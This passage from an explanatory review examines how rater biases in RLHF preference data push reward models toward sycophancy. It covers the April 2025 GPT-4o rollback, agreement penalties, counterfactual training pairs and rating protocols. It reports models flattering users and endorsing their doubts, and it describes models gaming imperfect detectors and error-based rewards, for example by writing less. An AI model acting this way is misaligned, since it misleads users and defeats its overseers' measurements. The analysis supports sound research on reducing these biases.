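### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

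An invented example shows how a modest change of this kind can matter. Suppose the main reward scores agreeing with a false belief 0.3 lower than correcting it, while the reward from user ratings scores agreeing 0.8 higher. If user ratings have a weight of 0.25, the total gap is −0.3 + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and if the weight is 0.5, the gap is +0.1. With β = 10 and a base model that agrees 30% of the time, the lower weight reduces agreement to 14% and the higher weight raises it to 54%.

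OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and its account did not include an experiment that changed only the user ratings. The explanation is still plausible, because people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues gave higher ratings to replies that took their side.

### Penalising agreement

Developers can try to correct the reward after the raters have finished. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove that, for a given β, the right λ stops agreement from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible, as measured by the KL divergence. In the worked example, a λ of 0.405 exactly cancels the reward gap, so agreement stays at its starting rate of 30%. The penalty therefore doesn't remove the sycophancy the model had before training.

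Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty themselves. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

The penalty requires a program that can detect agreement during training, which can be hard when a reply only implies it. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, to avoid penalising agreement with true ones.

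Training will still favour agreeing answers that the detector misses. If the detector in the worked example recognises 80% of agreeing answers and never flags a correction, the penalty removes the advantage of the detected answers, but the other 20% keep theirs. Agreement then rises only from 30% to 32% at β = 1, but it reaches 50% at β = 5 and 84% at β = 10.

A developer who measured progress with the same detector would see the opposite, because the share of all answers it flags would fall from 24% before training to about 5% at β = 10. Nearly all the remaining agreement would be the kind the detector misses. An independent check, preferably by people who know the right answers, is therefore as important as the penalty.

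### Adding pairs that contradict the lean

Another approach is to change the reward model's training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as jargon. They had a language model add the feature to the answer that raters had rejected, and kept the other answer labeled as preferred. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these counterfactual pairs and ordinary ones, so that the models would stop scoring answers higher for having the feature.

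| Feature | Change in conflicts with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Lists | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

On average, conflicts fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the reward models' scores on a general test of quality hardly changed. The method worked well for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models had clearly overvalued, but conflicts increased for flattery and lists, which they had not. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the feature always counts against an answer in the counterfactual pairs, even if people like it.

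For flattery, a reward model that conflicts more with the majority isn't necessarily worse, because people chose the flattering version about half the time and a developer may want the model to choose it less often. An independent judgment of which replies were too agreeable would be a better measure. The study evaluated only the reward models, so it doesn't show how a chat assistant would behave after training with them.

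Zahraei and colleagues repeated Tulu-3 8B's preference training with 1,119 pairs in which a faithful summary of a conflicting document was preferred to an unfaithful one. The retrained model reported 86.7% of the conflicting claims faithfully, up from 74.1%, and improved slightly on the claims it accepted. The gap in faithfulness between the two kinds of claims fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. But the researchers did not measure whether the model had become less capable, or more willing to help with dangerous requests, which the original preference training was partly meant to prevent.

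## Which labelling protocols keep raters on the target?

Developers can correct a bias in the labels with penalties and extra training pairs, or try to prevent it by changing the rating protocol. In the customer-service study of synthetic speech, changing only the question nearly doubled how often listeners chose the synthetic voice. Few other parts of a protocol have been tested in isolation, so the case for changing them rests mostly on reasoning about how the changes should work and on studies that changed several things at once.

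### One judgment or several

A rater who gives one overall label has to weigh accuracy against appeal, and the label records only the result. In this invented example, the rater adds the difference in accuracy to the difference in appeal and chooses the answer with the higher total.

| Pair | Accuracy | Appeal | One overall label | Accuracy first, appeal only to break ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
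| 1 | A better by 2 | B better by 1 | A | A |
| 2 | A better by 1 | B better by 2 | B | A |
| 3 | Equal | B better by 2 | B | B |

Answer B gets the overall preference label in both pairs 2 and 3. It deserves to win in pair 3, but in pair 2 it is less accurate. Separate labels for accuracy and appeal would show the conflict in pair 2 but not its size, since pairs 1 and 2 would get the same two labels. Options such as "slightly better" and "much better" recover some of that information.

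A developer with separate labels can train two reward models, but must then decide how to weight them. In the first section's example of 100 mixed pairs, the model trained on preference answers scores the departing outputs 0.49 higher than the faithful ones, and the model trained on closeness answers scores them 1.99 lower. Adding the closeness score with a weight of w gives a gap of 0.49 − 1.99w, which favours the faithful outputs once w exceeds about 0.25. With a single overall label, the raters set this weight and the developer never learns what it is.

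Rating each quality separately helps only if accuracy is one of the qualities. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared answers to coding requests on seven qualities, including clarity, tone and mental effort, and then gave an overall preference. The researchers told them not to judge correctness, because the study was about how well an answer suits a particular kind of user. Raters using labels like these could prefer a clear, friendly answer whose code doesn't work. Each extra question also takes time, and a rater who already likes one answer may favour it on every quality.

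An option that takes less work is to keep one label but tell raters what matters most. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* when they evaluated language models tuned to follow a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Three senior experts compared pairs of answers on six criteria, in rough order of priority: factual correctness, consistency with the framework, faithfulness to the prompt, completeness, quality of reasoning and overall usefulness. The experts were not supposed to let small differences in style decide the result.

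Under a strict order, one wrong digit in a date would outweigh any amount of useful explanation. An approximate order avoids this, but raters must again do some of the weighing privately. Sencar and colleagues had no comparison group without the priorities, so their study can't show whether the order helped. Even with it, the experts agreed only slightly more than chance, with an agreement score of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

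Longer answers also tended to win. The model tuned on expert-approved answers wrote 340 words on average, compared with 152 for the baseline, and the correlation between its extra length and winning was 0.36. Completeness was one of the criteria, and the framework often calls for context, so some of the longer answers probably deserved to win. It isn't possible to tell from these figures which answers those were and which won because they were padded.

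### Marked errors and corrections

Suppose a rater compares two ten-sentence answers and prefers the better explained one, which contains a false sentence. The label counts in favour of all ten sentences, including the false one. If the rater also marks the false sentence, the developer can penalise it and still reward the explanation. If the rater corrects it, the developer also gets a pair of answers that differ only in the error.

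Raters who are asked to mark errors still need the knowledge to find them. In the translation study by Freitag and colleagues, replacing crowd workers with professionals changed the ranking far more than asking the professionals to mark errors. Professionals also miss errors. Riley and colleagues had translators correct their own marks, and the corrections imply that the first pass had found only about 75% or 69% of the errors on the final list, depending on the language pair. The second pass added to the cost.

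Marking errors in the text also works poorly for omissions, because a missing warning has no words to highlight. Raters may mark nothing in two vague sentences but several errors in a full, mostly correct page. If the reward depends only on marked errors, the model can improve its score by writing less. Raters therefore need a separate place to record what is missing.

Corrections can introduce a different problem if the corrector rewrites more than the error. Sencar and colleagues' experts could write an answer from scratch, edit a model's answer or adapt material from other sources. In 91% of the 5,386 preference pairs, the preferred answer was an expert's and the rejected one was a model's. The two answers in such a pair can differ in length, style and organisation as well as in the fault that led to the rejection, and a model trained on them may learn any of these differences.

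Adding the pairs to training had no clear effect. The experts preferred the resulting model in 28.0% of judgments and the model trained without the pairs in 20.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The pairs made up less than 3% of the preference pairs in training, so the result is weak evidence of what a larger set of minimal corrections would do.

### Help with checking

Raters can penalise an error only if they notice it, and seeing the full text can help them notice. Professional translators chose the machine translation less often when Läubli and colleagues gave them whole articles instead of single sentences. But the full text helps only if the question gives raters a reason to use it. When Liu and colleagues asked workers how well summaries covered the key points, having the article barely changed how the workers ranked the summarisation programs.

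The evidence for checking chat answers is usually on the internet. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human comparisons, encouraged annotators to search for it, but that doesn't ensure that they did. Asking for a link to the evidence behind each disputed claim would show whether annotators had checked, though it would slow the work down. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also asked annotators who judged code to consider its comments and coding style. Both are reasonable criteria, but someone who doesn't run the code can judge them much more easily than whether it works.

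Expert raters need less help, but they are scarce. Sencar and colleagues' seven experts took about a year to produce roughly 2,800 model answers and 5,400 preference pairs. Extra time may also help ordinary raters, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues allowed a few minutes per output, so their study doesn't show how many more errors people would have caught with an hour.

A language model can also write a critique that lists possible errors for the rater to check. This can save a lot of searching, but the critique may be wrong, and raters may then reject a true answer. The invented figures below show why both effects matter. If the rater suspects an error in only one answer of a mixed pair, they choose the other. If they suspect both or neither, they choose the departing answer 60% of the time because they like its style.

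| Help for the rater | Real errors noticed | Faithful answers wrongly suspected | Departing answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 33% |
| A useful critique | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| A critique that only adds suspicion | 50% | 20% | 40% |

The useful critique improves the labels, although it makes false alarms four times as common. The other critique makes the labels worse, and a trial that counted only real errors found would not detect the harm. The critic may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the answers, particularly if both come from the same developer. The critique would then help raters least with the errors where they most need help, and one that reports no errors may make them less suspicious.

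### Ties and rejections

Sencar and colleagues gave their experts four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both fail. A tie meant that both answers were good and neither was clearly preferable. "Both fail" meant that neither answered the request adequately, or that both had serious errors.

These options mattered most when two models were similar. In the comparison between the models trained with and without the expert preference pairs, 36.4% of judgments were ties and 14.7% were "both fail". A forced choice would have turned these 51% into wins for one model or the other. If an irrelevant cue had split them 60 to 40, it would have shifted the margin by 10 points, more than the 7 points that separated the models.

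A rejection option also prevents the developer from rewarding the less bad of two failures, as could happen in the speech restoration study by Zhang and colleagues. Sencar and colleagues avoided this differently in their training data. Experts graded each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and the researchers built each pair from a satisfactory answer and an unacceptable one, so a difference in style between two acceptable answers never became a training label. But when every model's answer failed, an expert had to supply a good one.

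The main weakness is that raters set very different thresholds for failure. Three experts, who had all helped to develop the framework, judged the same 150 pairs comparing the baseline with the model tuned on the expert-approved answers. They chose "both fail" for 32.0%, 6.0% and 5.3% of the pairs. If a developer discards rejected pairs, the strictest rater removes five or six times as many as either of the others. Raters can also choose a tie to avoid a difficult comparison. Including some pairs with known errors would show which raters do this.

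Under the guidelines, critical errors such as invented quotations, references, studies and statistics would also typically outweigh an answer's other qualities. This makes sense for errors that make an answer look better, since a false reference can impress a rater who doesn't look it up. The rule works only if raters check references. An expert may recognise an invented quotation in their own field, but most raters would need the checking tools described above.

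### People who judge answers to their own questions

On some platforms, the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes the labels, and the models trained on them, more sycophantic. People who state a false belief usually hold it, so they may choose the answer that agrees with them because they think it is true. An independent rater may not share the belief. Shapira and colleagues distinguish raters' agreement with their own beliefs from a preference for supportive answers, which could also influence a rater who knows the user is wrong.

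Using independent raters instead of prompt authors should help most with unusual mistakes and least with common misconceptions. Suppose people who hold a false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose that answer 30% of the time. If prompt authors who hold the belief label answers to their own prompts, they will favour agreement 80% of the time. If one in five independent raters shares the belief, the figure falls to 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%, and the reward favours correction. But if four in five share it, the figure is still 70%.

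Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and we found no direct test elsewhere. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed three chat datasets, which only partly fit the conjecture. Chatbot Arena users, who judge answers to their own prompts, had the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But the overall preference for agreement was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF, whose workers only imagined being the author. In Community Alignment, annotators preferred the less agreeable answer by 7.7 points when users made unsupported claims about themselves, but the other two datasets had too few such pairs for a comparison.

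Sencar and colleagues' data offer another indirect check, because each expert judged answers to prompts from their own team and from the other two. The researchers found that the experts' judgments differed between the two kinds of prompt, but in no consistent direction. Some of that difference comes from the prompts, since the tuned model did much better on one team's than on the others'. Averaging over the three experts cancels differences in prompt difficulty and rater strictness. On average, experts preferred the model tuned on expert-approved answers to the baseline in 56.7% of judgments on their own team's prompts and 48.7% on the others'. For the model also tuned on the preference pairs, the figures were 45.5% and 45.8%, respectively. These results show no clear effect, and the prompts were test questions rather than statements of the experts' own mistaken beliefs.

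A proper test would have users and outsiders judge the same answers. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) used a similar design for another purpose. People rated the stylistic similarity in their own conversations, and three outsiders rated the same conversations as if they were the users.

To study sycophancy, researchers could collect messages that state beliefs, have experts identify the false ones, and write an agreeing and a correcting answer to each. The message's writer, an outsider who shares the belief and an outsider who doesn't would then rate both answers. A difference between the two outsiders' ratings would show that raters favour answers that agree with their own beliefs. A difference between the ratings of the writer and the outsider who shares the belief would show the effect of judging an answer to one's own message.

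### Consistent raters can still favour errors

People often change their minds when they see a pair of replies again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot replies and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of the repeated comparisons. If a rater has a fixed probability p of choosing one reply, they will make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1−p)². Ignoring ties, 68% agreement corresponds to a p of 0.8, so a typical rater would choose the reply they favour about 80% of the time.

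Agreement was 73.9% in the 46 comparisons where the first preference had been "much better" and 58.6% in the 29 where it had been "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. If larger samples show the same difference, developers could give the stronger labels more weight.

Repeat agreement doesn't reveal whether raters lean towards departures. The invented raters below each judge 100 mixed pairs twice.

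| Rater | Departing output chosen | Same choice on repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 50% | 50% |
| Has a 60% chance of choosing the departing output in every pair | 60% | 52% |
| Always chooses the departing output in the same 60 pairs | 60% | 100% |
| Always chooses the departing output | 100% | 100% |

The second and third raters are equally biased towards departures, but a consistency filter would remove only the second. The fourth rater would produce the worst labels and still pass any such filter. Collecting more labels will average out the noise from guessing, but more labels from the fourth rater will only make a reward model more confident in the error.

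Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters can also differ from other raters in a particular direction. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For each person and theme, such as self-harm, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected for randomly selected prompts. A ratio well below 1 indicated consistent judgment, and a higher ratio indicated inconsistency.

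The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they count 17 prompts that changed when the panels included only the more consistent annotators and 11 that changed when they included only the less consistent ones.

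However, the ratio may penalise careful raters. Suppose a theme has three dangerous requests and two harmless questions about safety. A rater who scores all five at 90 has no variance and looks perfectly consistent. A rater who scores the dangerous requests at 90 and the harmless ones at 10 makes the right distinction, but has a high variance and a lower average. This could explain some of the link between consistency and strictness. The study also had no independent measure of harm, so the 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

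Repeating some items is a more direct check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, five people label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, so 5% repetition adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but even with 20, the estimate for someone who is truly 80% consistent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The check can identify people who answer almost at random, but it can't rank the rest precisely. It also can't identify someone who misreads the question in the same way every time.

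### Changes in the rater's state

Raters may also judge differently after hours of disturbing material. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If many raters work under the same conditions, their labels could shift in the same direction.

Suppose raters give a share f of the labels in the altered state, and this state changes their probability of choosing a comforting answer by δ. The average probability then rises by fδ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 points. A 50–50 choice becomes 53–47, and the fitted reward difference rises by 0.12. Training can then amplify this small shift, as it can any other.

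Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If each group has n raters who give one label each, and the correlation between labels within a group is ρ, the effective number of labels is the total divided by 1 + (n−1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation does not change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. Agreement between raters in the same group doesn't rule out a shift, because they may all have shifted in the same direction.

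This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, but there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Their values for f, δ and ρ are illustrative. They propose checking whether a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material, but this requires records that AI companies rarely publish.

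Their planned pilot would not test this, because it uses the open model Tulu 3, whose preference labels came from AI judges. It would measure comforting language in answers to 200 prompts from three versions of the model, saved at successive stages of training. A difference between the versions could show that the measurements work, but not that human raters had changed. A developer with timestamps could learn more by randomising the order of the pairs. The same pairs would then appear early in some raters' sessions and late in others', so the pairs themselves could not explain a change in the choices.

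### An experiment that would isolate the protocol

To find out which protocol keeps raters on the target, researchers need to randomly assign raters to protocols and give every group the same pairs of answers. They could start with 400 accurate chat answers and pair each with a copy that has one added error but the same length and style. In half the pairs, they could also make the wrong answer more fluent or flattering, so that accuracy and appeal conflict. Experts who have access to the evidence and take no part in the rating would confirm which answer is wrong before any rater sees the pairs.

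| Group | Question | Material | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which answer do you prefer? | Both answers | A or B |
| 2 | Which answer do you prefer? | Both answers | A, B, tie or both fail |
| 3 | Which answer do you prefer? | Both answers and the evidence | A or B |
| 4 | Which is more accurate? Then, which do you prefer? | Both answers and the evidence | A or B for each question |
| 5 | The same two questions as group 4 | Both answers, the evidence and a critique | A or B for each question |

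Each comparison changes one part of the protocol. Groups 1 and 2 differ only in the answer options, and groups 1 and 3 only in the evidence. Comparing the preference answers of groups 3 and 4 shows whether judging accuracy first changes what people prefer. Comparing groups 4 and 5 shows the effect of the critique. Researchers can't assign expertise at random, but they can recruit experts and ordinary raters and randomise each set separately.

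The main result would be the share of pairs in which raters choose the wrong answer. For group 2, the researchers would also report ties and rejections, because a protocol can reduce wrong choices by letting raters avoid choosing. Another 100 pairs should contain two accurate answers, to measure false alarms. A further 100 should pair a flawed reference with an answer that corrects it, because a protocol that makes raters reject every departure from the reference would fail on these.

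Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% with 80% probability takes about 385 independent labels per group. If each rater judges 40 mixed pairs and the correlation between one rater's labels is 0.05, the number of labels needed is multiplied by 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, to about 1,140. Thirty raters per group would provide 1,200 labels, or three for each pair. Detecting a five-point fall would take about four times as many raters.

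The researchers could then train a separate reward model on each group's labels and test each one on new pairs. The test should include answers that language models wrote without being told to answer correctly or incorrectly, because results on matched pairs may not carry over to such answers. They did not carry over for Tulu 3's reward model on safety-related summaries.
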